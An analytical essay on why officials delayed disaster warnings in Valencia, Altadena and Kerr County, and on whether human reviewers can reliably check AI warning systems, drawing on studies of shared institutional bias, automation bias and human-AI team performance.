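| 8.57 pm | A second alert advises people to move to higher floors |

Suárez's testimony to the inquiry is unusually direct evidence that fear of panic shaped a warning. He said a fire service colleague had worried that his first text would cause a "stampede effect". The agreed version dropped the advice to seek high ground, and Suárez inferred that others had found it the most alarming part.

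Authority mattered at least as much, because Suárez and his staff had instructions to send nothing without the approval of the emergency plan's director. Senior officials wanted to inform the mayors first and set up a video call, but by then no mayor could connect. The coordination meeting also broke off for about 45 minutes when the outlook for the dam was worst.

The judge found that officials had spent time consulting the government's lawyers and translating the message into Valencian, the regional language. Once they had a text, a technician validated it in 2 minutes and 35 seconds, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*. The judge thought Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, acted too late because she was slow to realise that the decision was hers.

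The region's legal power to order people to stay indoors was also in doubt. According to messages that a deputy read out in the Congreso de los Diputados, the chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, wrote to Pradas at 8.08 pm that such an order would need a state of alarm, which the national government declares. Cuenca says his comments were not binding orders.

The wording was worth arguing about. Many people died in garages or cars, and the judge believes the discarded text might have kept some of them at home. But staying at home on the ground floor could also be fatal, and neither the discarded text nor the 8.11 pm alert mentioned that danger. A fast message with the wrong instruction could have sent people into the water.

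The judge considers that a message at 5.20 pm, with Suárez's advice to move higher, would have been fully effective, but this is also uncertain. Suárez testified that he was thinking of Utiel and then of the valley below the dam, while the deadliest flooding came down the Poyo ravine. Unless somebody had widened the alert area, his message might not have reached the people who died there.

Much of this is still before a court. Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, are under investigation, and nobody has been convicted. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge wrote of "clear signs" that they could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of the city. The region's High Court is more sceptical of the evidence. On 16 March and again on 27 April 2026, it declined to investigate Carlos Mazón, regional president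 on the day of the flood. It also questioned whether the late alert had caused the deaths, according to El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026). Mazón's lawyers deny any causal link. The judge has extended her investigation to the end of April 2027, and Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) notes that it may run longer.

The officials also disagree about what they knew. Pradas has argued that the region did not have enough information to warn anyone, but the judge rejects this. The president of the river authority has admitted that he did not warn the meeting about the rising flow, although doing so was his job. His agency says the region's emergency staff should have interpreted the data themselves.

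### The Eaton fire, January 2025

The Eaton fire started above Altadena, in Los Angeles County, shortly after 6 pm on 7 January 2025. The National Weather Service had forecast the windstorm and issued its most severe kind of fire-weather warning. The county ordered people in eastern Altadena to evacuate at about 7.30 pm but did not order those in the west to leave until about 3.25 am, when houses there were already burning. Nineteen people died, nearly all of them in the west.

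In a September 2025 review commissioned by Los Angeles County, the consultancy McChrystal Group found no single point of failure. The fire department, the sheriff's department and the county's emergency management office all had a part in evacuations, and the policies on who had authority were outdated and unclear. Around midnight, fire staff in the field suggested evacuating the foothills further west, but the order came about three hours later.

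Of the pressures on officials, unclear authority has the best support in this case, but practical problems could also explain the delay. High winds had grounded the aircraft that normally track fires, mobile connections were unreliable, and the agencies used separate software that did not share information well. The emergency management office was also understaffed. Many residents of western Altadena, a historically Black area, do not accept that confusion explains why their side of town waited so much longer. The review focused on alerts and evacuation procedures, so it does not settle that question.

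### Kerr County, July 2025

In Kerr County, Texas, the official warnings the public received before the worst of the flood came from the National Weather Service. It issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July 2025, a flash flood warning at 1.14 am on 4 July and a flash flood emergency, its highest level, at 4.03 am. The Guadalupe River rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes. More than 100 people died in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp.

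The county could send its own alerts, with local instructions. At 4.22 am a firefighter asked a dispatcher to use the county's phone system, CodeRED, to tell residents of Hunt to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it, according to radio traffic that ABC News obtained. Some residents received a CodeRED message about an hour later, and others not until after 10 am.

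The county's emergency management coordinator told state legislators at a hearing in Kerrville on 31 July that he had been ill and asleep until about 5.30 am. The sheriff said his staff had woken him at about 4.20 am. The county judge, who heads the local government, had been out of town. The delay in sending the CodeRED alert looks like a problem of authority, and the plan also had too little backup because it depended on three people being awake.

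Some evidence also suggests that past experience influenced officials. The county judge said soon after the flood that nobody had known this kind of flood was coming, though the valley was notorious for flooding. Money was also an obstacle, since the county had sought a state grant for a flood warning system several years earlier and failed to get it. Little public evidence suggests that Kerr County officials held back for fear of panic. Families of girls who died have sued Camp Mystic over its failure to evacuate, which is a separate issue from the county's alerts.

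### Do warnings cause panic?

Disaster research gives little support to the fear that warnings cause mass panic. Sociologists have looked for such panic since the 1950s and have found it rare, even among people in immediate danger. More often, people respond too slowly. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of American research, reports that people almost always delay after an alert. They ask others whether it is true, look for more information and try to gather their families before they leave. People check in this way whatever the hazard and however the warning reaches them.

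In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the correction took 38 minutes. Many people were terrified, but when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed Twitter posts from that morning, it found that people also passed the message on and tried to find out whether it was genuine. That is much closer to how people usually respond to warnings than to a stampede, though Twitter users are not a representative sample of the population.

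Officials have better reason to worry about where people will go. As Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, more than two million people left by road. Around 100 died in the evacuation, some from heat in stationary traffic and 23 in a fire on a bus carrying nursing-home residents. Those deaths are a reason to plan evacuations better, but withholding all information would not have been a sensible way to prevent them.

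Officials who worry about causing alarm do better to tell people exactly what to do. The National Academies found that warnings work best when they state the hazard, the place, the time, the source and the action to take. In Valencia, officials could have kept the instruction to go upstairs and explained that driving was dangerous.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Worries about warning fatigue, or the "cry wolf" effect, are better supported. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that in areas where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found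 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to say they had taken shelter.

By contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

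Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter most but also depend on housing, time of day and luck. The surveys relied on what people said they had done, and people may have overstated how well they responded. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published an experiment in 2015 that used a simulated road-salting task. In it, a very high rate of false alarms reduced trust and compliance, while a small reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved decisions. False alarms seem likely to do some harm, though probably less than many officials fear, and reducing them slightly seems unlikely to increase compliance much.

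Even if false alarms sizeably reduce the public's response, that does not automatically justify withholding warnings. Suppose a county has ten real floods over many years. Under a strict rule, it warns of six and 80 per cent of people respond, which is equivalent to everyone responding in 4.8 floods. Under a looser rule, it warns of nine, but more false alarms reduce the response to 65 per cent, which is equivalent to everyone responding in 5.9. The strict rule would protect more people only if the response under the looser rule fell below about 53 per cent. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the extra evacuations, but they show why an official who cites warning fatigue still has to weigh it against the floods the county would fail to warn of.

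### Hindsight, staffing and training

Everyone who studies these disasters knows how they ended, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect with a flood scenario in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked people whether a city should pay for precautions to protect riverside property. Three quarters of those who didn't know the outcome thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants were told that the flood had happened, and a majority of them called the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference to their judgments.

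The objection is a strong one in the Luxembourg case. The forecast index reached 0.8 before this flood, but Da Costa and colleagues do not report how often it reached 0.8 without a serious flood following. Without that number, we cannot tell whether warning at that level is a good rule or whether a warning on 11 July would have been right only by luck. When the inquiry asked whether the meeting in Valencia had started too late, Suárez agreed that an earlier start would have been better, but he similarly cautioned that he was giving an opinion after the event.

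The fairest way to judge officials is by what they could see at the time. By that test, their delays look worse in the later hours of each case, because criticism depends much less on hindsight once the hazard has arrived. Nobody needed a forecast to know that Utiel was flooding at 1 pm, or that the Guadalupe was over the road when the firefighter called. Luxembourg's red alert came many hours after the first flooding.

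Another objection is that officials were often ill-equipped, which would explain the delay without any bias. Fugate judges a local agency by whether its most junior employee could wake people at 3 am on a weekend, and he thinks a warning that takes more than 15 minutes to prepare and send is probably too late. Few agencies practise for this. Often one person runs the monthly test of the alert system, and Fugate says that person is usually away when the agency needs to send a real warning. Rob Dale, the Michigan emergency manager, described to Grist an official who has sent only one alert, 15 years ago, and now has to remember the training while a chemical cloud approaches and the phone rings.

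Staffing and equipment account for much of the delay in Kerr County and Altadena, and for the undelivered phone alert in Luxembourg. They explain less in Valencia, where the alert system worked and the technicians had a text by 6.38 pm, but needed permission from Pradas, the minister, to send it. More staff would not have removed that need, though training may still have mattered. Ara's *The DANA judge accuses Pradas and Argüeso of "botched negligence"* reports that the judge criticised them for not knowing what ES-Alert could do. If Pradas had rehearsed the plan, she would have known earlier that the decision was hers.

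## How the institution's biases reach both the AI and its reviewer

If agencies respond to the delays in Luxembourg, Valencia, Altadena and Kerr County by giving an AI system the first judgement and keeping an official only to check it, the official may share the system's errors. An agency that has overlooked a valley's flood risk for twenty years has files from that whole period in which the valley looks safe. A model trained on those files and a reviewer trained in that office may both be wrong about the same flood.

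### The shared-bias argument

The worry can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Institutions make errors in patterns, such as waiting for certainty or overlooking the same places.
2. An institution's records, labels and thresholds shape the AI it uses. (A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as "flood" or "no flood" for each past storm.)
3. The same institution trains, rewards and blames the reviewer.
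4. The reviewer therefore tends to accept the errors that the review is supposed to catch.

Even a diligent reviewer who distrusts computers could overlook a flood because her work has taught her to expect floods elsewhere. The argument therefore does not depend on automation bias.

Chun, Octavianti and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming disaster risk reduction with AI and big data*, accept something close to the second premise. They warn that incomplete or biased historical data can bias an AI system's results, and that models can be inaccurate where training data are scarce. Social media posts, which agencies increasingly use to follow a disaster, may leave out people who seldom go online. Chun and colleagues still want a responsible scientist or technical manager to make the final decision to trigger a warning. Leaving the decision to a scientist only helps with biased data if the scientist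 knows something the data do not show.

### A district with no gauge

Suppose a county's north and south districts each had ten dangerous creek floods in ten years. The south has river gauges and residents who phone the emergency office, so the county's log contains nine of its floods. The north has no gauge and poor mobile coverage, so the log contains only three of its floods.

The county trains a model on the log to predict which storms will cause a flood. If the model reproduces the log faithfully, its estimates will be 90 per cent of the true chance of a flood in the south and 30 per cent of the true chance in the north. A storm then arrives with a 9 per cent chance of flooding each district. The model gives 8.1 per cent for the south and 2.7 per cent for the north. The county warns when the estimate exceeds 5 per cent, so the system proposes an alert for the south only.

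The reviewer has worked in the office for twelve years and also thinks of the north as quiet. In the evening, a driver phones to report a lot of water on a northern road. If a vague call like this is one and a half times as likely before a dangerous flood as on an ordinary wet night, it should raise her estimate from 2.7 to 4 per cent. That is still below the threshold, so she waits. Had she started from the true figure of 9 per cent, she would have issued a warning before the driver phoned.

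A stronger report would outweigh her mistake. If a caller says that water is coming into houses, and such a call is twenty times as likely in a dangerous flood as otherwise, her estimate rises from 2.7 to about 36 per cent. But by then the flood has reached people. A shared bias does the most harm when the evidence is weak, which is also when a warning would give people the most lead time.

The creek floods some houses overnight, and the residents get themselves out. No crew attends, so nobody logs the flood. The northern district's record changes from three floods in ten years to three in eleven, so the next version of the model will rank the district slightly lower.

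An audit may not reveal any of this. Suppose that over the first ten years the model would have flagged two of the three logged northern floods and none of the seven unlogged ones. Its detection rate for northern floods would be 67 per cent when tested against the log, but its real rate would be 20 per cent. The agency needs records of the floods that the AI missed to test its reviewer, but most of those floods are absent from this district's files.

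### Analysts who noticed the bias and used the data anyway

No published experiment seems to have trained a warning model and its reviewers on the same faulty record. The nearest evidence comes from an epidemic exercise that did not involve AI. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) reports the exercise, held in The Hague in January 2020 with 24 participants, 21 with experience of crisis work and three students. Three groups each took charge of a fictional country with an outbreak based on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

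The researchers had planted a flaw in the data by splitting the case numbers for the worst-hit district in each country, so that each analyst had only one month of them. One of these districts had 310 cases over four months, the most in its country, but the analyst with the first month's figures saw five, the fewest of any district. The analysts had to merge their files to find the real total.

The three groups of analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps and tables for the people who would decide where to send help. Each group noticed that its members had different case numbers, and one told the other groups. None corrected the problem, and each ended up relying on one member's file. All three groups missed a second flaw, because only one analyst in each had the number of beds at treatment centres.

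Decision-makers then joined the groups and had an hour to place new treatment centres. Their position was similar to a reviewer's. One asked whether the data were trustworthy, and an analyst replied that group members had had different datasets. But the decision-makers, one of whom said "indecision kills", did not insist on a correction, and all three groups placed their centres using the faulty numbers.

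In the last stage, participants read one-line summaries of ten new datasets, five that supported their choice of priority district and five that contradicted it, and chose which they wanted to see. On average they chose 2.94 of the supporting datasets and 1.82 of the contradicting ones, a statistically significant difference (17 responses, p = 0.011). This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes.

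In the study by Paulus and colleagues, people who knew about the flaw still did not fix it. Similarly, a county could train its reviewers to recognise under-recorded districts, and they might still approve the model's ranking when a storm is coming. Paulus and colleagues attribute the failure to time pressure and the groups' wish for harmony, but they did not vary either, so we cannot tell whether more time would have helped.

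The experiment also supports only part of the shared-bias argument. Its participants came from the Red Cross, government ministries, mapping charities and universities, so their mistakes can't have come from one employer's training. The exercise does suggest that a second group of experienced people, asked to act quickly on a flawed analysis, may question it and still use it.

### People overseeing a risk score

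There is much more evidence on how people use scores in criminal justice. American courts use risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built one from the records of 47,141 defendants. They then asked 554 members of the public, recruited online, to predict the risk for 25 defendants each. Only some participants saw the score.

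People who saw the score did better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They wrongly rated 14.8 per cent of the defendants who kept to the terms of their release as likely to break them, compared with 17.7 per cent for people without the score and 10.1 per cent for the score itself. Their opinions of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. People who were more confident in their own predictions did worse on average.

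To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen used the ratio

I = (t − c)/(r − c)

where r is the score for a defendant, c is the average prediction of people who did not see it, and t is the average prediction of people who did. A value of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they copied it. The average was 0.61. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants also raised their prediction above the score in 30 per cent of cases involving Black defendants and 22 per cent of those involving white defendants.

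That last difference seems to have come more from defendants' criminal histories than directly from race. Participants who saw a long arrest record raised their estimate, although the score already accounted for the arrests. A warning reviewer could make the same mistake in the other direction. The northern district's low score already reflects its empty log, so a reviewer who lowers her estimate further after seeing the log counts the missing reports twice.

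A score can also change what people think the decision is about. Green and Chen (2020) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. According to the trade publication Government Technology, participants who used risk assessment tools gave more weight to the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, and didn't seem to realise their thinking had changed. Similarly, ranking districts by probability of flooding could draw attention away from a campsite where a flood is less likely but nobody could escape.

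These participants were members of the public making predictions for small payments, and judges or emergency managers might behave differently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in an experiment published in 2025. About 1,400 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still had some effect.

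In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is evidence for the third premise because it shows an employer's aims affecting what overseers think they are checking for. An emergency manager who believes the office's main concern is avoiding another embarrassing evacuation may review the AI's proposals with that in mind.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

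Ben Green, who co-authored the risk-score experiments, has used this kind of evidence to criticise laws and guidelines that rely on human oversight. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

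Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each output without examining it. Discretion does not help much if people use it badly, and he cites evidence that they often do. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, but they suggest that overseers should be able to reject the algorithm's advice, understand how it works and avoid depending on it. Officials can usually reject the advice already, and Green considers the other requirements either very hard to meet or unlikely to improve decisions.

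His second objection is that these policies make faulty systems easier to adopt. Because a person will be there to correct the algorithm, a government can buy one it would otherwise have rejected. If that person misses an error, the supplier and the agency's leaders can blame a junior employee. Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval.

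It is a strong case against assuming that oversight works, but it applies only partly to disaster warnings, in part because much of the evidence compares a person using an algorithm with the algorithm alone. A county that has no AI may care more about whether the AI and the reviewer together do better than the reviewer did before. In Green and Chen's first experiment, people did better with the algorithm's score than without it.

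The other limit is that the overseers knew little beyond what the score already used. Green and Chen's participants saw the same five facts as the score, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost nothing useful to add. Green mentions a more encouraging example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In particular, they avoided dismissing cases whose risk the score had underestimated, which is the mistake a warning reviewer would need to catch in the northern district. Disparities between groups of families were also smaller than if the county had followed the algorithm alone, apparently because the staff considered things besides the score.

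The Allegheny staff show that a reviewer can be useful even when she works for the institution that uses the algorithm. It matters more whether she has other information and acts on it. If she can see only the model's ranking and the log behind it, Green's pessimism seems justified.

### What a crisis adds

Tina Comes, who helped to design the Ebola exercise, has argued that crises add a further problem, because the biases of officials and AI affect each other over a series of decisions. She thinks this is more serious than replacing a biased official with a biased machine, which is how people often discuss AI. An early analysis directs attention to one place, people collect more information there, and the new information makes the first decision look right, so the original error becomes harder to correct with each step.

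Time pressure strengthens this effect because officials must make decisions with large and sometimes irreversible consequences before they can collect better data. Automation may also distance them from conditions on the ground. If software gathers and filters the reports, an official may never hear the hesitant call from the northern road. In a city, the police, volunteers, businesses and residents each act on their own partial information, so correcting the reviewer's map may not correct what the others believe.

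Comes argues that automating decisions such as declaring a famine or releasing aid before a forecast disaster gives more power to whoever chooses the data, the algorithm and the threshold. Comes is responding to some people who want automation in order to remove politics from these decisions. *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, by Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, used interviews and documents to study the humanitarian response in Yemen. Comes cites it as evidence that a push for more evidence-based decisions can amplify political bias.

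At a May 2026 panel covered in Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026), Ben Kite, a former head of British defence intelligence, said that people's biases become stronger in a crisis. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates, warned that if the metrics are wrong, "everything can look fine on the screen" while events go badly. Both supported human involvement. The panel mainly discussed missiles and other security threats.

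Comes's claim is plausible, but she offers it as a research agenda, and little of that research exists. In the Ebola exercise, early mistakes persisted among people working with spreadsheets. Nobody has yet shown how much better or worse the same people would do with an AI system's ranking.

### Does the AI have to learn the institution's habits?

The second premise is true of only some systems. A physics-based flood model calculates how rain runs off slopes and through channels. Its inputs don't include whether the county issued a warning, so it cannot learn an official's fear of blame. The leading AI weather models likewise learn from decades of reconstructed global weather, not from the decisions of emergency offices.

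Training on sensor data can help the neglected district. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained a model on thousands of rivers with gauges and tested it on rivers left out of the training data. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. A county could use such a model to estimate flooding in the north without relying on its own log, though small creeks in steep country remain harder to predict than large rivers.

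Systems that learn from what an agency's staff did are the most exposed to its habits. A tool that ranks emergency calls might learn from which calls dispatchers passed to a supervisor. If the dispatchers tended to ignore callers who spoke little English, the tool could rank those callers low. A drafting model trained on an agency's old alerts could reproduce their vague instructions.

Thresholds are harder to avoid, because even an excellent physical forecast needs a rule for when to act. In Luxembourg, the red warning depended on rainfall at one airport, so a better model connected to the same rule might have changed very little. An agency that says its AI is free of human bias because it runs on physics should also have to explain who chose the alert threshold and why.

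Even if the AI is free of the institution's bias, the reviewer may reintroduce it. In 2011, Kentucky required risk assessments to inform every pretrial release decision. The assessment recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90 per cent of defendants. As Green and Chen recount, the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back towards its earlier level. The judges may have had good reasons for some of these decisions, but the tool did little to change the courts' habits.

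A county with the same experience could have a good flood model but an official who dreads another needless evacuation. If the official kept rejecting the early warnings that the AI correctly proposed, review would make the county's warnings worse. The shared-bias argument as stated does not cover this case, because only the official is wrong, but the institution is still the cause.

### Does the reviewer have to share them?

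The first and third premises are also only partly true. Some errors don't arise from any institutional pattern. A lightning strike that damages a single sensor may cause the model to err without affecting what the reviewer expects, and a second check is well suited to catching such errors.

People in the same office can also disagree. In Valencia, Jorge Suárez evidently did not share all his superiors' fears, but he could not send his message without approval. So an institution can repeat its errors even through a reviewer who sees the danger clearly, if that reviewer cannot act alone or expects to suffer for it.

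The third premise is weaker when a different body does the reviewing. A federal forecaster checking a county's model has a different employer and different training. An engineer from the dam or a resident of the northern district may know about floods that the county never recorded. But outsiders have their own blind spots, and two agencies that use the same gauges are less independent than they appear.

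Different biases may also cancel out. Suppose the reviewer once missed a fatal flood and now warns when the estimated chance of flooding is 2 per cent, instead of the county's threshold of 5 per cent. When the model estimates 2.7 per cent for the northern district, where the true chance is 9 per cent, she rightly issues a warning. But in the south, where the model is nearly right, she will also warn for storms with a true chance of just over 2 per cent, which will cause many more false alarms.

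Experiments on pretrial release and lending by Green and his collaborators offer some hope of a similar offset. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk about them, describes people becoming more risk-averse when they saw an algorithm's risk assessment. The same effect in a warning office might counteract officials' reluctance to act, depending on which risk they had in mind. An official who mainly fears flooding would warn sooner, while one who mainly fears a false alarm might wait even longer.

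The conclusion should therefore be weaker than in the numbered version. A reviewer will tend to repeat the AI's institutional errors when both rely on the same records and she either has no other source of information or isn't free to act on one. This describes a small county office at night fairly well, but is much less true of a national forecasting centre with several models and contact with local observers.

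### What is particular to warnings

Most of the argument applies to any human oversight of AI, not just in disaster warning. A bank's past loans can shape both its lending model and its loan officers' idea of a good customer, and the same can happen in police forces and hospitals. The evidence from Green and the Joint Research Centre comes from settings like these.

Warnings make some parts of this problem worse. In a bail hearing, the defendant appears before a judge whether the score is high or low, so the judge always has a case to examine. When a model ranks a district as safe, often no case reaches the reviewer. Dangerous floods are also rare, so a county may need many years to discover that its model and its staff are both wrong about a creek. The shortage of time that Paulus and colleagues blamed for the unrepaired data is normal in warning work.

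In another respect, warning agencies are better placed than courts. The record of who was rearrested depends partly on where the police patrol, so biased policing can affect both the score and any test of the score. A flood leaves mud on walls and debris in fences even if nobody records it. County staff could visit the northern district after each large storm and measure how high the water came. The model and the reviewer both depend on the log, so adding the missing floods would improve the next version of the model and give the reviewer a reason to stop assuming that the north rarely floods.

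## When reviewers trust the machine too much or too little

Even a reviewer with her own sources of information has to decide each time whether to trust the AI or her own judgment. She may follow an incorrect alert or miss a flood that the system did not flag. Her attention may drift after months of quiet nights, and after years she may lose the skill to judge a river without help. She may also dismiss a correct alert because the last one was wrong. No controlled trial seems to have tested any of these effects at a warning desk. Emergency phone lines are the closest comparison, because dispatchers also have to act within minutes on incomplete reports.

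### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the caller often doesn't realise it, and the dispatcher has to work it out before telling the caller to start chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported a randomised trial of a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen second by second. When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

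The main comparison covered 654 flagged calls that a national registry later confirmed as cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised slightly more of them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, although the model had flagged the calls after about 1.4 minutes.

| Calls | Who judged | Arrests recognised |
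|---|---|---|
| All 1,110 confirmed arrests | Dispatchers | 77.5% |
| All 1,110 confirmed arrests | Model | 85.0% |
| 336 flagged arrests, alert hidden | Dispatchers | 90.5% |
| 318 flagged arrests, alert shown | Dispatchers | 93.1% |

The first two rows cover every call the model processed rather than the randomised comparison, and the dispatchers' figure includes some calls on which they saw an alert. The model had flagged every arrest in the last two rows, so those calls were probably easier than average. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

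The dispatchers had a reason to be sceptical: in the group that saw alerts, 82 per cent of the alerts were false. If dispatchers in both groups had received and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent about 1,500 more full emergency responses, or roughly 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7 per cent, which seems justified for a chance to save someone's life. But a dispatcher taking one call at a time sees mostly false alerts and doesn't see the overall effect.

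The trial could not test whether the absence of an alert made dispatchers less attentive, because the researchers randomised only flagged calls. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no reasons for its alerts. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

### How people and AI do together on average

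The Copenhagen result fits a larger body of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

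This average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on three tasks with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each. On one, identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On another, spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

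If the same is true of floods, an experienced hydrologist will improve on a mediocre model, while a county manager with little training may make a good model's warnings worse. But an agency can't apply the finding directly, because it seldom knows in advance whether its staff or its AI is better. The pooled scores also cover many kinds of performance and give no extra weight to the rare miss that kills people.

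Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes. Still, nearly all the studies are new, and the problem persists with more capable AI.

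Trials with doctors are broadly consistent with this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement.

### Following a wrong alert

Suppose a stuck gauge leads the AI to propose evacuating a valley where no rain has fallen. The reviewer approves the evacuation without looking at the radar image open on her other screen. This is automation bias, which overseers should be aware of under the European Union's AI Act.

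Some of the clearest measurements come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

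Experience helped a good deal, but very experienced specialists still got more than half of those cases wrong. The figures show how much a confident suggestion can sway people who are able to read the image themselves. A real product would probably be wrong less than 30 per cent of the time, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often radiologists are misled in practice.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of that benefit. The less experienced doctors were presumably also the least able to tell when the advice was bad. Most county emergency managers likewise have much to gain from a flood forecast but are poorly placed to tell when it is wrong.

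The Alabama emergency manager who published an inaccurate storm graphic in October 2026 was reviewing an image he had requested from a chatbot. Laura Myers told Grist that he wanted people in his county to focus on the risk from the hurricane, and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". A reviewer who receives an unexpected alert may wonder what prompted it, but this manager already had a message in mind, and a graphic that supported it gave him little reason to look further.

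Meteorologists use the term "sting jet" mainly for a narrow band of violent wind in certain storms outside the tropics, so a specialist who saw the graphic before publication would probably have been suspicious at once. The manager may have trusted the chatbot too readily, or he may not have known enough about storm winds to spot the error. If he didn't know enough, urging him to be more sceptical would have achieved little, but a call to the nearest National Weather Service office might have kept the graphic from being published.

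### Missing what the system did not flag

When the AI raises no alert, the reviewer's screen looks the same whether the creek is safe or the model has missed a flood. The best recent test of this problem comes from computer programming, where passing a test is like the AI raising no alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

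They fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agency would learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure.

Programming knowledge mattered more than familiarity with AI. The seven participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors, and the six who rated themselves beginners fixed 17 per cent, though both groups were small. How much participants had used AI agents made no detectable difference.

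Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Even so, careful checking is slow, and no participant was facing an approaching flood.

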